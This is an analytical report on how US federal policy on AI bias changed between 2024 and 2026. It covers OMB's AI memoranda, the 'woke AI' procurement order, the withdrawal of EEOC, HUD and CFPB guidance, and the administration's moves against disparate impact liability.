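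| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opting out of AI | Where practicable, with exceptions | In pilot programmes only, when possible |
| Public involvement | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
| Waivers | By the agency's chief AI officer | By the agency's chief AI officer |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

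Accounts differ on how much the new policies changed. A fact sheet republished in the Benton Institute's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* said they "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasised how much they kept, including chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, and M-25-21 gave the rest 60 days to do so.

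Brookings is right about the structure, since an agency must still assess a high-impact system, test it, monitor it and stop using it if it does not comply. But OMB substantially changed the provisions on discrimination. It removed the definitions of "algorithmic discrimination", "equity" and "underserved communities". In 2024 it had listed AI outputs that "have a discriminatory effect" among the sources of risk. The matching line in M-25-21 mentions only outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic", which fits disparate treatment better than disparate impact.

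OMB also shortened the list of presumed uses, dropping student admissions, emotion detection, tenant screening, home valuation and child custody but keeping loans and access to public housing. An agency must still treat an unlisted use as high-impact if it meets the general definition, but officials now have to reach that conclusion themselves.

Under M-25-21, the Department of Agriculture would still have to test its farm loan model and consider unlawful discrimination. The memorandum does not forbid officials from comparing error rates for Black and white farmers, but they could instead report that the model predicts repayment accurately overall and never discover the gap. A rejected farmer could appeal but might not learn that a model had been involved, although the department would still have to give any notice that other laws require.

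OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, made similar cuts. Contracts must still ensure compliance with the rules for high-impact AI. Agencies must still test systems independently using their own data, and must consider risks to civil rights throughout a purchase. But M-25-22 has no term requiring the results of demographic bias tests and no 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It applies to contracts that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025 onwards, and to older ones when they extend them.

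Under M-25-22, an agency can still ask a vendor for results broken down by race or sex, but it would have to negotiate for them. In 2024, it could cite a government-wide rule.

### Compliance in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed M-25-21's minimum practices. Extensions under the old rules would have expired by December 2025, so agencies that had one gained several months.

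OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually. The high-impact label therefore affects how much the public can find out, as well as which safeguards apply.

M-25-21 lists "pre-employment screening" for federal jobs among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. In August 2026, however, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards required for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

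That reading is possible because the test in M-25-21 is whether AI is a principal basis for the decision. A tool that only checks whether an application is complete has little influence. But if a tool ranks 900 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, it has in effect rejected the other 850. The words "significantly influence" in M-24-10 would have made the presumption harder to avoid. M-25-21 also warns that a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

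Staff cuts are another difficulty. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture had called human involvement in AI untenable with the department's reduced resources. M-25-21 requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". If the department cannot provide that oversight for a high-impact system, it must obtain a waiver or stop using the system. The official's remark suggests that a right to human review may have little effect if few people are available to do the reviews. It does not prove that the department has broken the rules, since many AI uses are not high-impact.

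### What "unbiased" means in the order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It covers the large language models that agencies buy, and calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI output.

The order's description of DEI in AI is broad. As quoted in the Meltzer Center's *AI Meets DEI*, it includes distorting facts about race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It also includes discrimination based on race or sex, the only item that clearly overlaps with civil rights law.

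Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". OMB explained how to apply them on 11 December 2025 in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04:

- **Truth-seeking** means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
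- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Under the last exception, a model can give a one-sided answer to a user who asks for the best case for a wealth tax. A developer that publishes an instruction telling its model to favour a viewpoint might also comply, because users could read the instruction.

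### What suppliers must document

M-26-04 applies to every large language model that an agency buys, whatever the agency plans to do with it. It does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too. Agencies must request four things from the vendor:

1. an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model
2. a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
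3. guides or other resources that help people use the model properly
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If agencies need more information, they may ask for it, including the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, its content filters, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. They should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

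The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias. However, the memorandum lists those results as optional. A vendor could satisfy the minimum requirements with documents that many model developers already publish.

Another optional item covers any change a company made to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", which includes American states as well as foreign countries. A company that adjusted its model to meet a state law on algorithmic discrimination might have to disclose the change to a federal customer that suspects such changes are ideologically biased.

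OMB also acknowledged that agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of larger products. How much a reseller can learn about a model, or change in it, depends on the developer's cooperation. But because the reseller signs the contract, it carries the immediate legal risk for a model it may not control.

### What happens if a supplier breaks the contract

Agencies had to include the new terms in every language model purchase they advertised or ordered after 11 December 2025, and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. For older contracts, they should add the terms where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend. OMB promised to share sample transparency terms, which the government's central purchasing agency was developing. M-26-04 expires two years after its issue date unless OMB extends it.

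If a model violates the principles, the agency can ask the vendor to correct it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default. After a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor must then also pay for taking the model out of service, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's explainer *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

OMB told agencies to describe the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". That phrase could also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The act applies only if the misstatement is material, and the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label in a contract is relevant to materiality but does not settle it. A vendor that sincerely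 but wrongly believed its model was neutral would have a good defence, because the act requires knowledge or recklessness.

### Arguments for and against the new rules

Supporters see the order as a defence of accuracy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says it protects against answers that serve ideologies like DEI "at the cost of accuracy". The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. A government that relies on a model for research has good reason to avoid such errors, and a buyer can reasonably ask how a supplier has shaped its product.

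Critics disagree about whether the rules are too harsh or too weak. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". One danger is that a cautious company may stop correcting stereotypes. A developer that follows NIST's advice to test for them, and stops its model from assuming that a "leader" is a man, could worry that an agency will call the correction a manipulation of sexual representation. M-26-04 does not forbid the correction, and its restatement of the neutrality principle leaves out the order's reference to DEI, but it gives companies no clear protection.

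Hickok (2026), by contrast, criticised the memorandum in the legal publication Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. This is a serious weakness even if one accepts the order's aims. An agency that receives only a model card and a usage policy has little basis for deciding whether a model is neutral. OMB set no test or passing score for models, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

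M-24-10 was mainly about how a system's errors and results affected groups of people, whether or not anyone intended the effect. M-26-04 is instead mainly about what a model says, and its rule for developers depends on whether they acted intentionally.

Suppose a vendor sells the Department of Agriculture a language model that summarises farm loan applications. The model answers questions about politics and history accurately and without taking sides. But when two applications are identical except for the farmer's name, it describes farmers with Spanish names as slightly less reliable. Under the 2024 rules, the department would have had to check for such differences before using the summaries as a principal basis for its decisions. Under M-26-04, the department could argue that the summaries are not objective, but the vendor could supply all four required documents without testing whether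 names affect the summaries. If the department found the problem, it could demand a correction or end the contract. The farmers would still have to bring any claim under civil rights law, and for a federal loan that claim would normally be against the department.

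## How was the order revoked, and what became of the guidance issued under it?

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the order's instructions to federal agencies, but it repealed no statute or regulation and did not automatically withdraw the guidance agencies had published. Agencies took down much of that guidance, some of it within days and some eight months later. HUD's guidance on tenant screening is on neither of the withdrawal lists the department published in 2026, so it probably remains formally in place.

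### Three executive orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in section 2 of *Executive Order 14148* (2025), signed on 20 January, though accounts of the revocation often name the wrong executive order. Biden's order was one of 78 orders and memoranda on the revocation list, by the count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Trump gave reasons for the list as a whole but none specific to AI. He wrote that the previous administration had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in government, and that DEI had replaced merit with a "preferential hierarchy".

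The list also included Executive Order 14091, so the definition of algorithmic discrimination that Biden's agencies had used lost its official basis the same day. Trump told two White House advisers to review agency actions taken under all 78 documents and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

On 21 January, Trump signed *Executive Order 14173* (2025), which does not mention AI but revoked Executive Order 11246, on which the Labor Department's guide to AI in hiring largely rested. President Lyndon Johnson had issued that order in 1965 to prohibit job discrimination by federal contractors and require them to take affirmative action. Trump argued that companies and public bodies were using race and sex preferences that devalued individual merit and could violate civil rights law.

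The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) of 23 January was the first of the three orders to deal mainly with AI. In it, Trump described Biden's order as already "revoked", but he also wrote that the new order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", which probably explains much of the confusion. The policy database of the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, dates Executive Order 14179 to 20 January and lists it as revoking both Biden's order and "all actions taken under it".

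Trump directed three White House advisers to review the actions taken under the revoked order and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", or propose to do so. Until the changes were final, they had to offer whatever exemptions the law already allowed. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda on federal AI, and the office replaced them ten days late.

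Trump's stated reasons on 23 January were that existing policies acted as barriers to innovation and that AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The first reason applies more to the reporting duty for powerful models than to the work on discrimination, which mostly produced advice that companies could ignore. Still, a cautious company might treat an agency's advice as binding to avoid an investigation.

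### Why statutes and regulations survived

The revocation on 20 January 2025 left Title VII unchanged, because only Congress can repeal a statute. Employers that used biased résumé screeners were still subject to it.

Regulations are also fairly hard to remove. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its decision before it repeals a regulation. HHS needed about ten months to go from proposal to final rule when it repealed the disclosure duty for health software developers. The rule on home valuations took effect more than eight months after Trump revoked the order.

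The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts interpretations and policy statements from the public comment process. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency can reverse an interpretation without asking for comments. An agency can therefore withdraw guidance with a short memo, or delete the guidance from its website and stop relying on it.

Regulations are generally durable, but those for the contractor programme were an exception. The Department of Labor had issued detailed, binding rules, but the parts on race and sex rested on Executive Order 11246 rather than a statute. When Trump revoked that order, those parts lost their legal basis, although they remained in the regulations until the department could formally remove them. The department proposed removing them in July 2025.

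### What happened to each document

| Document | Issued | Removed or withdrawn | By what act | Replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC on disability and hiring software | May 2022 | Late January 2025 | Removal from the website | No replacement known |
| EEOC on adverse impact from hiring software | May 2023 | Late January 2025 | Removal from the website | No replacement known |
| Labor's guide for federal contractors | April 2024 | Probably early 2025 | Removal from the website after Executive Order 14173 | Not by February 2026 |
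| Labor's best practices on workers' well-being | October 2024 | No formal withdrawal known | None known | No replacement known |
| HUD on digital advertising | 29 April 2024 | 17 September 2025 | Memo, then a Federal Register notice in April 2026 | No replacement known |
| HUD on tenant screening | 29 April 2024 | Probably not formally withdrawn | Absent from both Federal Register lists | No replacement known |
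| CFPB opinion on background screening | January 2024 | May 2025 | Federal Register notice covering 67 documents | No replacement known |

### Guidance for employers

The EEOC took down its AI pages about a week after Trump revoked the order. The pages included two documents that explained in plain terms how disability law and Title VII apply to hiring software, and warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool. Both documents were older than the order, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis. But they were "technical assistance", which the commission's chair could approve without a vote by the other commissioners, and a new chair could remove them just as easily. Employers lost that explanation, but their liability did not change because it comes from the statutes.

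The Labor Department's guide for contractors was also withdrawn. *Federal Contractors Navigate AI in Employment Decisions* (Werner, 2024) reported in a February 2026 update that the guide "remains withdrawn from official government platforms" and that the department had not replaced it. The article is on the blog of BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits.

The end of the programme behind the guide affected contractors more, because OFCCP could no longer use the programme to inspect their hiring tools for race and sex bias. Under Executive Order 14173, the office had to immediately stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action, and contractors could keep following the old rules for only 90 days, until 21 April 2025.

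OFCCP still enforces two statutes that protect disabled people and certain veterans in contractors' workforces. For example, it can investigate a shipyard with Navy contracts if the shipyard's video interview tool marks down blind applicants. If the tool marks down Black applicants, they have to rely on Title VII, which normally means filing a complaint with the EEOC before they can sue. Werner reports that OFCCP also received less money for the 2026 financial year.

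Executive Order 14173 also created a new risk for contractors by requiring agencies to state in every contract that compliance with "all applicable Federal anti-discrimination laws" is material to payment. The order pairs this term with a certification about DEI programmes, but the term's wording is broad enough to cover a biased screening tool. A contractor that knew its tool violated Title VII and kept billing the government could therefore face a claim under the False Claims Act. That knowledge would be hard to prove if the contractor had never tested the tool.

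Labor's best practices on workers' well-being were voluntary from the start, so employers or developers that had adopted them could continue to use them.

### HUD's withdrawal of its advertising guidance

HUD acted later than the employment agencies and gave more detailed reasons. On 17 September 2025, its fair housing office withdrew the guidance on digital advertising, along with documents on subjects such as assistance animals and criminal records. In *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents*, Gibbs (2025), the official then running the office, told staff and outside organisations not to rely on any of them and added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

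The public notice followed almost seven months later, on 6 April 2026. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight documents. The September memo had nine entries, apparently because HUD listed one memo on criminal records twice. In both the memo and the notice, HUD relied on two of Trump's executive orders on deregulation, 14192 and 14219, and did not mention the revocation of the AI order.

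HUD said it would withdraw any existing guidance that failed one or more of three criteria:

1. A statute requires the guidance.
2. Its interpretation is consistent with the relevant statute or regulation.
3. It reduces the burden of complying with the law.

Few documents could meet all three criteria. Agencies mostly write guidance because a statute is unclear, not because Congress has told them to. The advertising guidance would fail the first criterion even if it interpreted the Fair Housing Act correctly. HUD did not say which criterion each document failed, so the withdrawal does not show that HUD now thinks online platforms are outside the act.

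The withdrawal could still matter in court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges may give weight to an agency's view of a statute if they find it persuasive, and they consider whether the agency has been consistent. A renter who sues a platform over ads shown to a skewed audience can repeat the guidance's arguments, but the platform can reply that HUD no longer supports them.

### Did housing providers lose anything they needed?

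HUD's main defence was that nobody had a right to rely on guidance, because everyone understood that it was not binding. It also argued that agencies sometimes use guidance to impose duties on the public without the accountability of formal rulemaking. The second argument has some merit, since HUD's advice that platforms should run housing advertisements through a separate process was quite specific, and a platform under investigation might not have felt free to ignore it.

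Housing advocates objected that the documents were useful even though they were non-binding. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *HUD Publishes Notice Removing Fair Housing Guidance Documents* (2026) describes them as "benchmarks for housing providers and advocates to use" and warns that withdrawing them creates uncertainty. According to an article on JD Supra, which publishes lawyers' commentary, HUD's documents had provided frameworks for applying the act, some for more than a decade.

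The coalition pointed to a passage in the April notice where HUD encouraged anyone who may have violated the Fair Housing Act by following the old guidance to correct the problem immediately. HUD promised to consider such efforts favourably but kept its discretion to pursue violations. The notice does not repeat HUD's earlier promise, made in September, to give low priority to enforcement against companies that departed from the guidance while it was withdrawn.

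The warning probably matters little for advertising, because a platform is unlikely to have broken the act by removing targeting options, as HUD advised. It matters more for lenders with credit programmes for disadvantaged racial groups, which another of the withdrawn documents had supported. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, suggests that mortgage lenders are abandoning such programmes.

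The advocates have the better case that the guidance was useful. A large platform can pay lawyers to work out what the Fair Housing Act requires of an advertising algorithm, but a landlord with twelve apartments probably can't. Withdrawing the guidance doesn't reduce that landlord's legal duties, and it may make them more expensive to find out.

### Is the tenant-screening guidance still in effect?

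HUD issued its tenant-screening guidance on the same day as the advertising guidance, but did not include it in the September memo or the April notice. It is also missing from a second group of withdrawals. *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents* (Woll, 2025), dated 25 September 2025, listed 12 documents, and part of a 13th, that no longer expressed the views of HUD's general counsel. HUD announced those withdrawals in the Federal Register in July 2026, and the list in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) does not include the screening guidance either.

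In November 2025, HUD's secretary wrote a letter about criminal records in tenant screening. The letter listed three rescinded documents, all about criminal or arrest records, according to CARH (2025), a rural housing association. Johnson and Williams (2025) note that the letter did not change the underlying legal requirements for admissions and evictions.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's list *Project 2025 and the Administration's Actions* (2025) appears to contradict this by reporting that HUD withdrew guidance on housing technology "such as tenant screening". But it names only the advertising guidance and two January 2023 documents about the *SafeRent* case: a Justice Department press release and the government's statement to the court. HUD may have listed the *SafeRent* documents in another memo, dated 16 September 2025, which also withdrew guidance. If that memo had covered the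 2024 screening guidance, the alliance would probably have named that guidance.

HUD appears to have left the screening guidance formally in place but stopped acting on much of it. The guidance relies heavily on disparate impact, and in the 16 September memo HUD told its staff to prioritize intentional discrimination. NCLC (2026) reports that HUD has removed memoranda, statements and press releases that mention disparate impact from its guidance repository. HUD has also withdrawn the earlier documents on criminal records that the screening guidance built on.

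HUD's guidance on tenant-screening software was never a rule, and HUD has probably not repealed it. The 2023 ruling that allowed the claim against SafeRent still stands, since HUD cannot withdraw a court's decision. But HUD is unlikely to bring a case for a rejected renter based on the guidance.

HUD has also put pressure on the state and local agencies it pays to investigate housing complaints. They receive up to $3,600 for a full investigation. Roth (2025) warned in *Transmittal Memo*, part of a package of funding conditions, that HUD would not pay for complaints based on traits the Fair Housing Act does not list, such as using a housing voucher. The attached grant terms bar the agencies from issuing findings based on disparate impact. An agency that accepted this money would find it hard to pursue a complaint like the one against SafeRent. Democratic state attorneys general have sued over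 HUD's new guidance for these agencies, according to American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance*.

### Guidance for lenders and screening companies

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, including its January 2024 opinion on background screening and its 2021 warning about name-only matching. HUD later repeated the CFPB's grounds almost word for word. The Fair Credit Reporting Act did not change, so a tenant whose report includes a stranger's eviction can still sue under it, but can no longer cite the 2024 opinion as the bureau's current view.

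The Federal Housing Finance Agency had issued less guidance on AI bias, but in March 2025 it forced out staff in the division that examined Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for fair lending, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance. These two companies buy a large share of American mortgages, and their underwriting software influences which loans lenders offer. The alliance, which strongly opposes these policies, argues that nobody was left to monitor the companies' compliance.

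If so, losing examiners may matter more than losing any document, because lenders in Black and colleagues' study gave so much weight to examinations. The agency could make that change quickly, but to repeal its fair lending regulation for the two companies, it first had to publish a proposal, which it did in July 2025.

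## Can unintended discrimination by AI still be challenged under federal law?

Yes, but the people it harms now usually have to bring the case themselves. Under disparate impact law, a job applicant or renter can still sue over a biased algorithm without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Most of these rights come from Congress or the Supreme Court, so a president cannot remove them. Since April 2025, Trump's administration has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law and has begun deleting it from federal regulations.

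Biden's approach to AI depended heavily on disparate impact, because algorithms can discriminate without anyone intending it. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, it would not have required most of what agencies advised under the 2023 order.

### Executive Order 14281

Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", on 23 April 2025. The order is not specifically about AI, but it aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *New Executive Order Addresses Disparate Impact Liability*.

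Trump's main objection was that a company that can lose a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to take race into account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) complains of policies that "rebalance outcomes along racial lines". It also summarises the instructions:

- All agencies had to give low priority to enforcing statutes and regulations to the extent that they include disparate impact liability.
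- The attorney general had to repeal or amend the disparate impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.
- The administration had to review its pending investigations, lawsuits and court-approved settlements that relied on disparate impact.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which opposes the policy, says in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order pushed agencies to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions the agencies had already won. The order also required the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

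Trump could not repeal Title VII, but he could stop most federal enforcement because agencies have wide discretion over which violations to pursue.

### What agencies have changed

| Agency | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Stop examining national banks for disparate impact | In effect since July 2025 |
| EEOC | Close complaints based only on disparate impact | Internal instruction, September 2025 |
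| Justice Department | Remove disparate impact from its Title VI regulations | Final, December 2025 |
| CFPB | State in Regulation B that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims | Proposed November 2025, apparently completed in 2026 |
| HUD | Delete its regulation on disparate impact in housing | Proposed January 2026 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Remove the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests from federal personnel rules | Interim final rule, July 2026 |
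| Labor Department | Remove its race and sex rules for federal contractors, including its copy of the 1978 guidelines | Effective 26 October 2026 |

If the EEOC closes a worker's complaint, called a charge, the worker can still go to court, normally within 90 days of receiving a notice of the right to sue. But the worker loses a free investigation by an agency that can demand an employer's records, including those about its software.

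The Justice Department announced its Title VI change on 9 December 2025 (Elletson, 2025, *DOJ Scrubs Disparate Impact From Enforcement Regulations*). The department reasoned that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and gives agencies no power to prohibit anything more. The Education Department has moved in the same direction for schools and colleges.

In housing, HUD's proposal would leave judges to decide how disparate impact cases work. In lending, the end of disparate impact examinations at national banks may matter as much as any change to Regulation B, given how much weight lenders in Black and colleagues' study gave to examinations.

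### The Justice Department's case against the EEOC's guidelines

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the commission interprets them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, that they are not.

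The argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which prohibits the government from discriminating intentionally but allows neutral laws with unequal effects. The government also may not pressure others to discriminate in ways that would be illegal for the government itself. According to the office, nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others, so employers who fear liability for those effects will make race-based decisions to even out their results, and the government will have caused those decisions.

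The office did not conclude that courts should strike down this part of Title VII. Instead, it proposed a narrower reading in which unequal results matter only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia had suggested in 2009 that disparate impact might be constitutional as a tool to "smoke out" hidden intent. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). To achieve this, the Office of Legal Counsel set three limits:

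1. The employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
2. The applicant has to show, from the first complaint onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity.
3. The applicant has to prove that another practice would cause less disparity and work just as well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

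The résumé screener passes 30% of men and 18% of women, and gives extra points for an unbroken work history. Courts have required employers to prove that such points are related to the job. Under the first limit, the employer might win just by arguing that steady employment is a reasonable sign of reliability. Under the third, a version that passed many more women but predicted performance slightly less well would not help the applicants' case.

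Some AI tools could fail even this test. A model might mark applicants down for the file format of their résumés, which has no plausible connection to most jobs. An employer that cannot explain what its tool measures would also struggle to defend it as rational, unless it had data showing that the scores predict job performance.

The office's reading fits poorly with the statute. Under Title VII, applicants can win if the employer either fails to justify the practice or refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The office calls evidence of an alternative an "essential" condition of any liability, so applicants would need it even when the employer had no good justification.

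The reading also conflicts with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. A power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the company still lost. The office now presumes that similar requirements are job-related. It argues that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts count heavily against the company, but the Court said that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

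Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. An employer can cite it in court, but the judge can reject it.

### What *Ricci v. DeStefano* shows

The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotions, and white firefighters did better than the others. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit, so it discarded the results. Firefighters who had expected promotion sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that the city had intentionally discriminated by race, because it had no "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would have lost a disparate impact case.

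In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, New Haven risked a lawsuit whatever it did. The office acknowledges in a footnote that the city could not show it was likely to be liable for disparate impact, but treats this as further support for its argument, because fear of liability alone led the city to discriminate.

According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former agency leaders responded that the opinion itself puts employers at risk. An employer that stops testing its hiring software because of the opinion could still lose to a private plaintiff under the ordinary rules.

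*Ricci* also gives defenders of disparate impact a good reply to the claim that New Haven was trapped. The Supreme Court found that the exams were job-related and that the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, so the city could have kept the results and defended itself. Under the ruling, employers already may not discard a valid test just because of its racial results. The Court expressly declined to decide whether disparate impact liability is constitutional.

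The Court also said that employers designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A vendor that compares ten equally accurate versions of a screener and sells the one with the smallest disparity resembles an employer designing a test. An employer that re-ranks this week's applicants because too few Black applicants passed is closer to New Haven's position. Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting scores or setting different cut-offs by race or sex.

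### Are the Uniform Guidelines gone?

The office aimed much of its criticism at the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and explain how an employer can show that a hiring test is related to the job.

The EEOC had apparently not published a final rule rescinding them by early December 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission was under White House review in October. The commission's published timetable, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes as aspirational, called for a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027.

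The final step could come quickly. By 6 October, the White House had received a draft rule ending the EEOC's 2012 guidance on criminal records, according to Littler's *EEOC Preparing to Repeal Guidance on Use of Arrest and Criminal Records*. The EEOC voted to rescind the guidance on 28 October, with immediate effect.

Two of the other agencies behind the guidelines have already dropped them. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed them from its hiring regulations in July, though it still requires job-related tests for federal posts. The Labor Department's copy was removed on 26 October, along with the rest of its race and sex rules for federal contractors. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* lists the removed rules.

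The EEOC is handling the guidelines in two parts. Under Title VII, it can issue binding rules only on procedure, records and reports, as it acknowledges in its regulatory plan. The sections on validation and the four-fifths rule are only its interpretation, so it can withdraw them without asking for public comment. But it must publish a proposal and consider comments before it can end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity.

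The recordkeeping part may matter more for AI, because plaintiffs need to know which applicants belong to which group. The lack of data on age has already caused difficulty in *Mobley v. Workday*.

The EEOC has also voted 2–1 to move towards ending the yearly reports in which employers with at least 100 workers count their staff by race, sex and job category. The commission estimates that the reports cost employers about $273 million a year. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that investigators and employers need demographic data to detect disparate impact. Lucas answered by citing the June opinion, according to Seyfarth.

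### What employers and vendors would lose

If the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, employers will lose a familiar way to defend themselves, while applicants will keep their right to sue. Ogletree Deakins describes this as losing a "safe harbor" and a "validation roadmap". The guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence that a test is related to a job:

- Criterion-related validity means that scores correlate with performance on the job.
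- Content validity means that the test covers important parts of the work, like a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the test measures a trait, such as attention to detail, that matters for the job.

A vendor can currently design one study to this standard and show it to all its customers, although each customer still has to check that the study fits its own jobs. Without the guidelines, customers might ask for different kinds of proof.

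Large employers might also regret losing the four-fifths rule. Suppose 20,000 men and 20,000 women apply through the same software, which passes 30% of the men and 29% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.97, but the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is statistically significant despite being tiny. Vendors that process millions of applications will find many such gaps. The four-fifths rule helps companies argue that these gaps are too small to be worth pursuing.

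Employers would also lose a statutory defence for relying in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretation of Title VII. Something similar happened this summer when the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers could no longer use the defence for later actions based on those guidelines, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers.

SIOP (2025), the professional society for industrial psychologists, warned that without the guidelines, "merit" could mean whatever an individual manager thinks it means. It cited research suggesting that well-designed selection methods can raise productivity by 20–50%. That figure applies to good tests in general, which employers could still use without the guidelines. Many of the society's members earn a living from designing and validating tests, so it has an interest in the matter.

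The Office of Legal Counsel reasonably argues that the guidelines are too demanding. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and many employers rely on long technical manuals to understand them. They also date from 1978, long before vendors could retrain a screening model in an afternoon. These are good reasons to write a shorter, more modern standard, but the EEOC has not announced one.

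Courts may still apply the principles. The Supreme Court relied on the EEOC's earlier testing guidelines in *Griggs*, and many later rulings use the same ideas about validation. Ogletree Deakins therefore advises employers to keep their validation records and to analyse their data through lawyers, so that the results are privileged, as Workday's bias tests were.

### Does liability push companies towards quotas?

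The Supreme Court has taken this concern seriously for decades. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), it warned that if employers could be taken to trial on statistics alone, quotas might be their only practical protection. It repeated the warning in 2015 even as it upheld disparate impact claims in housing.

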